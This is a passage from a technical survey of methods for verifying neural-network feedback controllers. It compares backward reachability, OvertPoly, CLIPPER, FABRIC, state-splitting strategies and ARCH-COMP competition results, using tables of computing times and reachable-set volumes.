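Boxes can also fail because of their shape. Suppose a robot starts directly to the left of an obstacle, and its controller steers it above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. Any box that contains both routes also covers the obstacle between them. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) avoid this by starting from the obstacle. They compute the states from which the controller would lead the robot into it in one step, then the states that lead to those, and so on back through the horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the starting set, the robot is safe over that horizon.

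A verifier can't run the network backwards, because a ReLU returns zero for every negative input, so a zero output doesn't determine the input. Rober and colleagues therefore first ignore the network and compute a box containing every state from which some permitted action could lead to the target. They then analyse the network forwards over this box and keep the states from which the network's action might lead to the target. A box around these states becomes the target for the next step back.

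On a linear model of the robot, forward reachability took 0.5 seconds but failed to prove safety, while the backward method proved it in 2.0 seconds. On a nonlinear model, concrete backward steps with OVERT's segments were enough to prove safety over nine steps.

Wrapping error builds up in this direction too. For the nonlinear robot and a different target, Rober and colleagues tried a hybrid scheme with a symbolic query after every third concrete step. Their plots show tighter boxes at the symbolic steps, but they report no error figures. The bounds still loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular. For a double integrator, the group did report errors, using linear programs instead of MILPs. With one-step calculations, the last box had 25.5 times the area of the tightest possible box. Symbolic analysis, which included the constraints of all steps up to the target,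 reduced this to 5.7 times. It added almost no time because linear programs are quick to solve, and both versions took about 0.85 seconds.

Sometimes a single backward step is enough to prove safety over every horizon. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, the first backward set that Rober and colleagues computed lay entirely inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter it on the next step or any later one.

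### A cheaper enclosure for curved dynamics

OVERT's MILPs become slow to solve when the equations of motion are complicated or a query covers several steps. Akinwande and colleagues introduce OvertPoly in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, which still uses OVERT's segments for functions of one variable but combines them differently. OvertPoly lays a grid over the current box and stores a lower and an upper bound on the function at each grid point. It divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates the bounds between their corners. For a sum of two functions, it adds their bounds at each grid point. For a product, it takes the most extreme values in each grid cell, which gives looser bounds, though a more precise method is available for problems with few dimensions.

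OvertPoly also leaves out equations that can't affect the variable it is bounding. This reduced the time from 186 to 12 seconds on ACC, a cruise-control problem with six state variables, where each equation involves only two or three of them.

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the tool built on OVERT, and with CORA, which carries forward sets with curved boundaries and solves no MILPs. The table gives each tool's computing time and the volume of its final set.

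| System | Steps | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.73 s; 0.0524 | 1.12 s; 0.0527 | 0.71 s; 1.84 |
| ACC | 50 | 111 s; 0.0132 | 12.3 s; 0.0134 | 4.8 s; 684,160 |
| TORA | 20 | 984 s; 0.643 | 562 s; 0.666 | not proved; 603 |
| Car | 50 | 16,348 s; 0.0000098 | 3,941 s; 0.0000156 | crashed |

On ACC, CORA's final set has about 50 million times the volume of the others, but the proof still succeeds because the property involves only some of the state variables. On TORA, the property involves all of them, and CORA's sets are too large to prove it.

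Both MILP tools covered the car's 50 steps in five symbolic queries of ten steps each, so the largest query contained 5,000 ReLUs instead of 25,000. For the other systems, they used only concrete steps. In separate OvertPoly experiments on the car, with slightly different settings, five steps took 24 seconds and the final box had about 4 times the volume of the starting box. Thirty steps took 32 minutes and the ratio was about 105, while 50 steps took 66 minutes and the ratio was about 62. Between 30 and 50 steps, the time grew only slightly faster than the number of steps, and the box shrank. Over those steps, the controller evidently brought the car's possible states together faster than the wrapping error enlarged the box.

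Symbolic queries also take a lot of computing time in OvertPoly. On a model of an aircraft's orientation, again with six state variables, Akinwande and colleagues increased the symbolic depth from 1 to 20. OVERTVerify passed three hours of total computing time at depth 3, while OvertPoly was still below three hours at depth 20. By then, however, OvertPoly's boxes were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. Extra depth improved precision less with the looser enclosure because each additional copy of the dynamics added its own approximation error to the query.

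The ReLUs were not always the main obstacle. On TORA, tighter bounds reduced the number of undecided ReLUs from 126 to 53 but saved only about a tenth of the time. The car's encoding contained only five undecided ReLUs, although its controller has 500 neurons, so the nonlinear equations of motion probably took up most of the time.

### Is the controller unsafe, or the box too large?

An overlap between a box and the bad states may be a false alarm. In the rotating system, a property such as "a stays below 0.6 from the second step onwards" is true, but concrete reachability fails to prove it at every step.

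Concrete reachability can't by itself distinguish a false alarm from a real violation. A solver can find a state in one box that leads to a bad state in the next, but the box doesn't record how the system would reach the first state, or whether it can. CARV has the same limitation, because it returns "false" without an initial state that anyone could test. For the robot, Rober and How calculate that no method that uses boxes could succeed once the obstacles' radii have grown by more than 0.33, because even the tightest boxes would then overlap the obstacles. Beyond that point, a failure doesn't show whether any real run hits an obstacle.

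A symbolic MILP that goes back to the initial set provides more information. If the verifier requires the last state to be bad, any solution includes an initial state from which an engineer can simulate the real equations of motion. If the simulation also reaches a bad state, the controller is unsafe. If it doesn't, OVERT's segments were too coarse for this run, and shorter ones may remove the false alarm. When the equations of motion are linear, the encoding is exact, so every solution is a real run. A hybrid scheme loses this advantage after its first jump, because later queries start from a box instead of the initial set.

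A safety proof by a tighter method also shows that a looser method's failure was a false alarm. OVERTVerify proved TORA safe, so CORA's failure to do so was due to its abstraction. If the tighter method fails as well, the question stays open. The volume ratios that Sidrane and Tumova report are useful then, since a ratio of 38 makes a false alarm much more plausible than a ratio close to 1. The ratios can't exclude a violation, because even a million simulated runs may miss a rare one.

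Simulations can confirm a suspected flaw, as they did for Rober and colleagues' nonlinear robot. The backward sets stretched far to the right of the obstacle, where the controller should have been driving the robot away. This looked like accumulated error, but some robots simulated from the first of these sets did turn around and hit the obstacle. The network represented the robot's heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, and both endpoints mean "right". Its output was close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so in between it had to pass through π, which means "left". The controller was still safe for the chosen starting set, which lay on the other side of the obstacle. If the angle had run from −π to π, the flaw would have appeared on that side and made the system unsafe.

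### Training a controller that loose bounds can verify

The size of the boxes depends on the controller as well as the verifier. Akinwande and colleagues retrained the TORA controller, keeping the same number of layers and neurons, to imitate a conventional controller. OvertPoly then took 2 seconds instead of 562 for the same 20 steps.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains controllers to be easier to verify. At every training iteration, the program uses CROWN and concrete reachability to compute a box bounding the reachable states at each step of the run. It then changes the network's weights to improve a score calculated from the boxes alone. The score rewards boxes whose centres are close to the goal and penalizes boxes that overlap an obstacle. It also penalizes the total volume of the boxes, so the training favours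 controllers that CROWN can bound tightly.

Chaudhury and colleagues isolated the effect of the volume penalty by training two controllers for a simple vehicle, with penalty weights of 4 and 0.05. The vehicles behaved almost identically in simulations, but the boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the larger weight. A verifier that used only these boxes could therefore prove a property for one controller and fail for the other, even though the two are equally safe. Someone who is free to retrain then has a reason to change the controller, even if the abstraction caused the failure.

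This method trained controllers for a vehicle that passes two obstacles in 24 steps and a quadrotor with six state variables that flies past two obstacles in 20 steps. Concrete boxes were enough for both proofs. In an earlier attempt with a purely linear controller, the simulated vehicle also avoided the obstacles, but one of its boxes touched an obstacle, so the proof failed. Success isn't guaranteed, because the score discourages overlaps but doesn't forbid them. The method also can't help with a controller that can't be changed.

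Another term in the score rewards boxes that stop changing late in the run. Without it, the boxes often kept growing or moved past the goal, even when simulations suggested that the vehicle would stay there. Adding the term produced a box at step 23 that lay entirely inside the box at step 22, so the step 22 box is an invariant that the vehicle can never leave.

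## Can splitting states or trajectories extend the horizon?

When a box is too loose to prove safety, a verifier can divide the states into smaller pieces and analyse each piece separately. Bounds are usually tighter on a smaller set, and several processors can analyse the pieces in parallel. How many more steps the verifier can prove safe depends on where along the run it splits and what it does with the pieces afterwards.

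### What each split has to prove

A verifier can split the initial set, the set of states at a later step, or the run itself. The conditions for a sound proof differ:

- If it splits the initial set, the pieces together have to cover every allowed initial state, and the verifier has to prove each piece safe over the whole horizon.
- If it splits the states at step t, the pieces have to cover every state the system can reach at that step. The verifier has to prove the first t steps safe, and then the remaining steps from each piece.
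- If it cuts the run into segments, it needs a joining set of states at each cut. It has to prove that every run entering a segment through one joining set avoids the bad states and leaves through the next. The following segment can then start from that next set, whatever happened before.

Pieces may overlap, which only adds computation time, but a gap between them would make the proof unsound. If the proof fails for one piece, the verifier can split that piece again and keep the results for the others.

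### Splitting the initial set

In the halving system, interval arithmetic could prove that x stays above −0.5 for one step but not for two. Splitting the starting range [1, 2] at 1.5 gives these ranges:

| | From [1, 1.5] | From [1.5, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | [0.25, 1] | [0.5, 1.25] |
| After step 2 | [−0.25, 0.875] | [−0.125, 1] |
| After step 3 | [−0.6875, 1] | [−0.625, 1.0625] |

The property now holds for two steps, but both pieces fail at the third. Each step still makes every range 1.5 times as wide, so halving the starting width delays the growth to any given width by about 1.7 steps (log 2 / log 1.5).

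The number of pieces needed for a longer horizon follows from a short formula. In this system, interval arithmetic halves the centre of a range at each step and multiplies its width by 1.5. A piece with centre c and width w therefore has the lower bound c/2ᵗ − w·1.5ᵗ/2 after t steps. The leftmost piece has the lowest bound, and it determines how many equal pieces the proof needs:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
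|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 58 | 3,326 |

Everett and colleagues describe a partitioner that lays a uniform grid over the initial set, so with several state variables, the number of pieces is the product of the divisions along each variable. If four variables each needed as many divisions as the halving system, three steps would take 81 pieces and ten steps more than 11 million.

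Often only some of the variables need splitting. In the benchmarks of Akinwande and colleagues, a robot starts within a small square with its heading and speed exactly zero. The tool immrax splits only the two position coordinates, using a 15 by 15 grid of 225 pieces. Splitting all four variables 15 ways would give 50,625 pieces. For the car, immrax splits only the heading, into two parts.

Everett and colleagues also describe a partitioner that uses simulation to decide where to split. It simulates random runs and draws a box around the simulated states at each step. Then it repeatedly picks the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond these boxes and cuts it in half. Pieces whose computed sets already lie within the boxes need no further splitting. The simulations only guide the splitting, so the proof doesn't depend on whether they include the extreme cases.

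Splitting works best with bounds that are quick to compute. Everett and colleagues combined their linear bounds with partitioning and compared the results with those of an earlier method that used semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimization that gives tighter bounds for a single set. They report that their approach reduced the excess fivefold and took 1/150 of the computing time.

### Splitting again along the way

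The figure of 58 pieces for ten steps assumes that the verifier splits only once, at the start. In the halving system, it can do much better by merging the pieces after each step and splitting the result again. The two halves of [1, 2] lead to [0.25, 1] and [0.5, 1.25], which merge into [0.25, 1.25]. Splitting this range in half and taking another step gives [−0.125, 0.875], and repeating this gives [−0.3125, 0.6875].

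The merged range always has width 1. Its lower end approaches −0.5 but never reaches it, so using two pieces per step is enough to prove the property at every depth. Ten steps take 20 one-step calculations, compared with 580 when the verifier follows 58 pieces separately.

This works because the true system brings states closer together. Suppose the verifier cuts a range of width W into pieces of width h. The system halves the distance between the pieces, and interval arithmetic adds some excess width to each piece. The next merged range has width W/2 + h, so the excess from earlier steps shrinks. If the system spread states apart quickly enough, the merged range would keep widening no matter how finely the verifier cut it.

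Merging can also discard relations between variables. In the rotating system from the previous section, a verifier could divide the square between −1 and 1 into four quarters and calculate an exact box for each after one step. Merging the four boxes into one would give the original square, so splitting would not have tightened the bound. Keeping them separate reduces the covered area from 4 to 3, while the true set has area 2. But a verifier that never merges has more pieces to track after every split.

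### How CLIPPER chooses its splits

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that decides during the search whether to split a neuron or a state, and at which time step. CLIPPER represents the whole horizon as one graph, with a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each time step. It bounds every nonlinear part of this graph between two linear functions, then combines these functions to bound later states in terms of the initial state and the disturbances.

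For the controller, CLIPPER computes these functions with methods from the same family as CROWN. For the equations of motion, it starts from OvertPoly's grid of bounds and fits one linear function below all of the lower bounds and another above all of the upper ones. This method is fast, but its bounds are loose when a function curves strongly. At step 15 of the car problem, an alternative that split the equations into simple functions, as OVERT does, gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

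CLIPPER searches by branch-and-bound, starting from a single subproblem that covers every run. If the bounds don't settle a subproblem, it estimates how much each possible split would improve them, makes the best one and adds both halves to its list.

A neuron split fixes a ReLU's phase, while a state split adds a condition such as "the speed at step 12 is at most 1.4" to one half of the problem and the opposite condition to the other. To compare different kinds of split, CLIPPER calculates how strongly the final bound responds to a small change at each point of the graph, and uses the size of this response to estimate how much a split would improve the bound.

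Splitting a state in the middle of the horizon takes extra work, because linear functions fitted to one half may not be valid for the other. CLIPPER therefore restarts concrete reachability from each half to find new ranges for the remaining steps, then fits new functions to those ranges. If a cut falls between the lines of OvertPoly's grid, CLIPPER widens the region it analyses to the next line, so the two regions overlap.

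Akinwande and colleagues tested whether splitting later states is worth this effort. They compared a version that could split only the initial set with one that could also split later states. Both stopped after creating 96 children.

| System | Where it splits | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Start only | 86 s | 0.00000739 |
| Car | Any step | 108 s | 0.00000540 |
| Aircraft orientation | Start only | 2,272 s | 0.000000453 |
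| Aircraft orientation | Any step | 2,619 s | 0.000000271 |

Splitting later states reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for the car and 1.7 for the aircraft. Because the car has four dimensions and the aircraft six, the sides of the boxes became only about 8 percent shorter on average. The version that could split at any step also took 25 percent longer for the car and 15 percent longer for the aircraft. The experiment doesn't show how much tighter the results would have been without later splits if that version had been given the same extra time. The gain is much smaller than in the halving system, where merging kept the number of pieces constant.

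CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the twelve benchmark problems. Its first pass over the car problem found only seven unstable ReLUs. Most of the error came from the equations of motion, and state splits reduce that error directly. CLIPPER might split neurons for a controller like Aurora, whose difficult queries contain hundreds of ReLUs and no complicated physics.

### Controllers that see images

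Some controllers receive camera images, and nobody can write down exactly which images a given state might produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) therefore replaces the camera with a generative network, as an earlier study had done. The network produces an image from the system's state and a few additional numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image this network can generate, which may not include every image a real camera could take.

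Their method divides the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, it calculates a set containing every state the system could reach from there, and marks all the cells that this set touches. The next calculation starts from the marked cells. This repeatedly splits and merges sets of states, but the pieces have fixed positions, and a set that touches only the edge of a cell counts as filling the whole cell.

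The earlier study combined every possible action with every state in a cell, which made its analysis loose. Cai and colleagues avoided this by attaching the equations of motion to the network (composition). They also connected two or three copies of this combined network and returned to the grid only after the last copy (unrolling). They ran shorter queries from the same cells to cover the steps in between.

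The first test used an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second while its controller steers it towards the centre of the runway. The state consists of the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the grid has 128 by 128 cells. The table gives the number of cells marked two steps after starting from a single cell, and the number marked once the set stops changing when the start is a much larger region.

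| Method | Two steps from one cell | Final set |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 55 | 661 |
| Composition | 40 | 383 |
| Composition with two copies | 25 | 240 |

The sets stopped changing after 22 to 26 seconds of simulated motion, so each final set is an invariant, even though no query contained more than two copies of the controller.

In an emergency braking system, the state consists of a car's speed and its distance from a stopped vehicle, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The controller acts 20 times per second. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. With one copy per query, which meant returning to the grid after each step, the verifier could prove none of the remaining cells safe. With two copies it proved 384 safe, and with three it proved 2,669, leaving 3,868 undecided.

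The failure at one copy comes from the size of the cells. Each is 0.6 metres long and covers a speed range of 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step. But the set of its next positions touches the neighbouring cell, so in the next calculation it can start anywhere in that cell. Even an almost stationary car 60 metres away can therefore cross the whole grid in 99 calculated steps, while the real car would cover at most 1.5 metres.

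Cai and colleagues reduced this error by making the controller act less often, so that the car moves further between returns to the grid. With three copies per query, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 percent at 20 actions per second to 7.4 percent at 10 and 3.5 percent at 5. The slower controllers brake slightly worse, and the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7 percent at 10 actions per second and 4.4 percent at 5. A finer grid would also reduce the rounding error, but it would contain more cells to analyse.

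Queries with more than three copies took too long. Each copy contains the image generator as well as the controller, and adds four variables for the surroundings. A query with three copies therefore has 14 inputs, only two of which describe the car's state. The grid would also become unmanageable for a larger state, since dividing each of four variables into 100 intervals makes 100 million cells.

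Akinwande and colleagues later ran CLIPPER on the 3,868 undecided cells and settled 1,116, leaving 2,752 open. About 1,100 of the settled cells appear to have needed no analysis of the network. Drag slows the car a little even if the controller never brakes, so a car that is far enough away and slow enough will stop in time whatever the controller does. Akinwande and colleagues split only states in this experiment, and they expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits as well.

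### Choosing the joining sets

The grid method calculates the joining sets, but an engineer can also propose them in advance, which is useful if a long run consists of similar parts. *Case Study* (2019) examines a small racing car whose neural controller steers it using laser distance measurements. The track is effectively a square, with every corner turning right by 90 degrees. Suppose a verifier proves that a car entering a corner within certain limits on position and heading always leaves it safely and enters the next corner within the same limits. That proof then covers any number of corners and laps, though its depth depends on the length of one corner rather than the length of the race.

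*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applies this kind of decomposition to a racing car on a track divided into segments and to a taxiing aircraft that relies on a camera. For the aircraft, one segment is 20 steps in bright light and another is 20 steps in the dark, so the analysis can cover a change in lighting between them. The racing car model assumes that the controller always correctly recognises which kind of segment it is on. A proof by segments needs an assumption like this whenever the controller changes its behaviour from one segment to the next.

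In a related approach, *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) takes separate controllers that have already learned simple sub-tasks and checks whether using them in some order always completes a larger task from every state in a given initial set.

The hard part is finding joining sets that are neither too small nor too large. Suppose each segment of the halving system is a single step and every cut uses the same joining set. The set [1, 2] is too small, because a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.5 and leaves it. The set [−1, 2] is too large, because it contains bad states. The set [0, 2] works, because one step takes it to [0, 1], which lies inside it. A solver that handles one copy exactly could therefore prove the property at every depth. Whether a joining set is good enough also depends on the verifier. Interval arithmetic couldn't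 use [0, 2], because it calculates a next range of [−1, 2].

If the same joining set works at every cut, it is an invariant, and the search for one can fail in the ways described for controllers with memory. Allowing different sets at different cuts makes the conditions easier to satisfy, but an engineer or a tool has to find each set. An engineer can often draw a suitable region from simulations when there are two state variables, but with six or twelve, the region has to capture relations between variables that are hard to see, and a box may be too crude.

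### Working from both ends

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute sets from both ends of the run, so they do not have to guess the joining set. FABRIC divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target, and the two calculations meet at step F.

To prove that the system avoids bad states, FABRIC computes a backward set, which contains all the states from which the system might enter a bad state within B steps. The forward sets must not overlap the bad states, and the forward set at step F must not overlap the backward set. If a run reached a bad state within B steps after step F, its state at step F would belong to both sets. The proof remains sound even if both sets are larger than necessary.

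Proving that the system reaches a goal is harder. The backward set must contain only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal under any disturbance, and the forward set at step F must lie entirely inside it. An overapproximation of the backward set is unsuitable because it could include states that miss the goal. In the version used for the final comparison, FABRIC samples points from a larger box and keeps those from which forward analysis confirms that the system reaches the goal. It then looks for a large box within the region these points span and checks that whole box with another forward query.

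Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, using OvertPoly's enclosures for both. These are the times in seconds for the largest of three controllers for each system:

| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, bad states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft orientation | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

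One forward run can settle both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward calculation for each. With its two times added together, FABRIC was about 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis for the large car controller and 2.2 to 2.3 times as fast for the two smaller ones. It took about twice as long as forward analysis for the aircraft and nearly eight times as long for TORA.

Replacing only three of the car's 50 forward steps saves a surprising amount of time. A likely reason is that FABRIC's last forward query then covers seven steps instead of ten. If that query takes most of the time, removing three steps from it saves far more than their share of the horizon suggests. This explanation is a guess, because the published times aren't broken down by query.

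Backward steps take a lot of computation, so FABRIC covers at least three quarters of the horizon with forward steps. A backward calculation starts by searching the system's whole operating region. FABRIC narrows the search by computing a box of possible predecessors, using that box as the new search region, and repeating until the box barely shrinks. For the aircraft, this cut the volume of a five-step backward set about 200-fold, from 25,700 to 125, but increased the time for the large controller from 2.4 to 10.4 minutes.

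The sets that guarantee success are the most sensitive to the number of variables. Five backward steps with the sampling method took 9 to 14 seconds for TORA, about two to three minutes for the car, and around an hour and a half for the aircraft. The aircraft has six state variables, and samples cover a six-dimensional box much more thinly than a four-dimensional one. The equations of motion matter too, since TORA and the car both have four state variables but took different amounts of time. The proof can also fail at step F, where the forward and backward sets meet, even if every real run reaches the goal, because the forward set is too large and the backward set is too small.

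## What horizons have published studies reached?

Complete solvers have answered queries containing 2 to 20 copies of a controller, depending on the system. Tools that enclose the reachable states one step at a time often cover 50 steps, and one such proof covers 500.

Many of the longest proofs come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools with a category for neural controllers. Its organisers choose the systems, starting sets, properties and horizons. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, for four tools and 12 problems. The table combines some of these results with studies from earlier sections. "Settled" means that a complete solver returned SAT or UNSAT, and a dash marks a missing value.

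| Study | System | State variables | Neurons | Method | Steps | Step (s) | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Quadcopter | 2 | – | Reluplex | 6 | – | 1 hour | proof, then out of time |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Quadcopter | 2 | – | exact regions | 25 | – | 1 hour | proof, then out of time |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Pendulum | 2 | – | exact regions | 51 | – | about 30 min | counterexample |
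| Eliyahu and colleagues | Aurora, heavy losses | 30 inputs | 48 | SMT | 8 | – | hours | proof; no answer at 9 |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | Pensieve | – | 384 | SMT | 8 | – | about 1 hour | proof |
| Amir and colleagues | Aurora, heavy losses | 30 inputs | 48 | k-induction | 5 | – | 4.5 hours | proof for all time |
| Mandal and colleagues | Docking craft | 4 | 20 per layer | windows of states | 1 to 12 | – | – | proof of progress |
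| Hosseini and colleagues | Lunar Lander | – | 64 | RNSVerify | 5 | – | 8,649 s | settled; out of time at 6 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Lunar Lander | – | 64 | MILP with propagated bounds | 10 | – | 396 s | settled |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Pendulum | – | 10 | MILP | 20 | – | 183 s | settled |
| Rober and colleagues | Nonlinear robot | – | – | backward boxes | 9 | – | – | proof |
| Rober and How | Robot, two obstacles | – | – | CARV | 52 | – | 9.3 s | proof |
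| Cai and colleagues | Braking car with camera | 2 | – | unrolling and grid | 3 per query | 0.05 | 374 GPU-hours | 2,669 cells proved, 3,868 undecided |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Quadrotor | 6 | – | concrete boxes | 20 | – | – | proof |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | – | FABRIC | 50 | – | 794 s | proof |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | 500 | CLIPPER | 50 | 0.2 | 79 s | proof |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | CORA | 50 | 0.1 | 33 s | proof |
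| Sasaki and colleagues | CartPole | 4 | – | CORA | 500 | 0.02 | 227 s | proof, smaller starting set |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Double pendulum | 4 | – | JuliaReach | 18 | 0.02 | 0.4 s | counterexample |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Docking craft | 4 | 512 | CORA | 40 | 1 | 95 s | inconclusive |

Only five rows give the greatest depth the tool could reach in the time available: the two for the quadcopter, Aurora at 8 steps, RNSVerify at 5 and the braking car at 3. In most of the others, the researchers or organisers fixed the horizon in advance, so the tool might have been able to go further.

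### The competition results

All four tools in the 2026 competition enclose the reachable states. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial bounds on the system's motion. JuliaReach also uses polynomials for the motion, but encloses the network's outputs differently. immrax uses intervals or sets with flat sides, while CORA uses curved sets. The organisers ran all four tools on the same server, with 64 cores and 995 GB of memory.

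All the problems except VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, have continuous motion. Their controllers act at fixed times and hold each action until the next one, and the proof must also cover the time in between.

At least one tool settled every problem except the docking spacecraft and CartPole. (For VerticalCAS, the tools fixed in advance how the pilot chooses among the permitted accelerations, which makes the problem easier.)

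The quadrotor is one of the two largest systems, with 12 state variables. Its controller has to bring the altitude close to a target within five seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that vary at the start, which has a trillionth of the original volume.

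CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has the longest horizon in steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, and must keep the cart centred and the pole upright for the last two seconds. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, from a starting set 40 percent as wide as the official one in each of the four variables, or about 2.6 percent of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the tools' enclosures looser, which would explain why most of the tools failed.

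CORA may have succeeded at such a depth because of the controller. The cart starts up to 0.04 metres from the centre and must end within 0.001 metres of it, so the loop must shrink the range of possible positions at least 40-fold. A loop that contracts this strongly can also shrink the errors from earlier steps.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which set five tools the same 12 problems. The returning tools settled essentially the same problems in both years. The main change was that JuliaReach's developers rewrote part of its software. One double pendulum proof took 14 minutes instead of 40, but still covered the same 20 steps.

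### CLIPPER and five other tools in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues ran their own comparison of CLIPPER with five other tools on problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER has not taken part in the competition. They used nine of the systems, leaving out CartPole, the double pendulum and VerticalCAS. Two of the nine have more than one controller, so there were 12 instances, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps.

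They also replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps using the forward Euler method, which gives the next-state formula in the first section. Each tool then analysed the same discrete system.

In the table, times are in seconds, "no" means that the tool reached no conclusion, and "n/a" means that it could not handle the instance. An asterisk marks the four instances whose specifications do not hold. For these, the times measure how long a tool took to compute the reachable sets, not to prove anything.

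| Instance | State variables | Steps × length (s) | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC (cruise control) | 6 | 50 × 0.1 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 × 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no | 562 | 984 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | n/a | n/a |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 × 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | n/a | n/a |
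| Unicycle (the car) | 4 | 50 × 0.2 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no | no | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Single Pendulum* | 2 | 20 × 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 × 0.1 | 14.6 | no | 61.1 | no | n/a | n/a |
| Attitude Control | 6 | 30 × 0.1 | 3.5 | no | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 × 0.1 | no | no | no | no | n/a | n/a |
| Docking | 4 | 40 × 1 | no | no | no | no | n/a | n/a |
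| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 × 0.2 | 865 | 265 | no | no | n/a | n/a |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 × 0.2 | 105.5 | 7.4 | no | no | n/a | n/a |

Akinwande and colleagues count ten instances as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA, but four of CLIPPER's and three of CORA's are false specifications, which leaves six proofs for CLIPPER and five for CORA. Both tools proved four instances with at least 30 steps, and CORA was faster on three of them. On the Unicycle, CORA took about a sixth of CLIPPER's time, probably because its sets can rotate with the car's heading and CLIPPER's boxes can't.

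CLIPPER's advantage over the MILP tools is clearer. On the Unicycle, it was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly and 200 times as fast as OVERTVerify. Those two tools handled only four of the twelve instances. Seven of the others have controllers with smooth activation functions, which their encodings don't support, and the eighth, the Airplane, was too large. The two tools' times for the Unicycle and TORA match those in *Polyhedral Enclosures* to the second, so they may come from the earlier runs.

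The other tools were designed for continuous time or configured for it in the competition, so converting the problems to discrete time could have put them at a disadvantage. Akinwande and colleagues therefore checked their settings against the competition scripts. They found they had run CORA with one general configuration, so they reran it with settings for each problem. CROWN-Reach had no discrete mode, so they changed its source code. It proved the cruise-control, Unicycle, quadrotor and both navigation problems in the official competition but none of them in the discrete comparison, so its discrete results are weak evidence of how it performs on the original problems.

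No tool settled the discrete version of the quadrotor, although CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the continuous one. The published results include no explanation for the difference.

### How the model of time changes the answer

A specification can hold in continuous time but fail in discrete time with the same controller. In the official competition, several tools proved that TORA 2 and TORA 3 reach their goal, yet both specifications fail in the discrete version.

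A short calculation, which is not in the paper, explains the difference. TORA's cart swings on a spring, and the controller can influence it only by moving a weight, which changes the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1. Without friction, a real cart would keep swinging with the same amplitude, but the forward Euler method with step length δ multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²) at every step. With δ = 0.5, the amplitude grows by 12 percent per step and about triples over ten steps. Moving the weight cannot offset this growth, so no controller could reach the goal in this version.

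The same calculation raises a problem with TORA 1, which requires the cart's position and velocity to stay between −2 and 2. If the cart starts near position 0.65 and velocity −0.65, a one-second Euler step takes it to position 0 and velocity −1.33, approximately. After the second step both are about −1.33, and after the third the position is about −2.67. Even with the best possible controller and starting state, the position would be below −2.3 after three steps. The specification is therefore false for the equations and step length that Akinwande and colleagues print, although they count it as proved. Their experiments probably used a shorter step or a different model, so the 20 steps may not cover 20 seconds.

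For the single pendulum, results differ even between two continuous models. The angle has to stay between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that immrax, which models a controller that adjusts its action continuously, found a violation. In that counterexample, the pendulum starts at the upper corner of the starting set and doesn't reach the permitted range in time.

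### The docking problem

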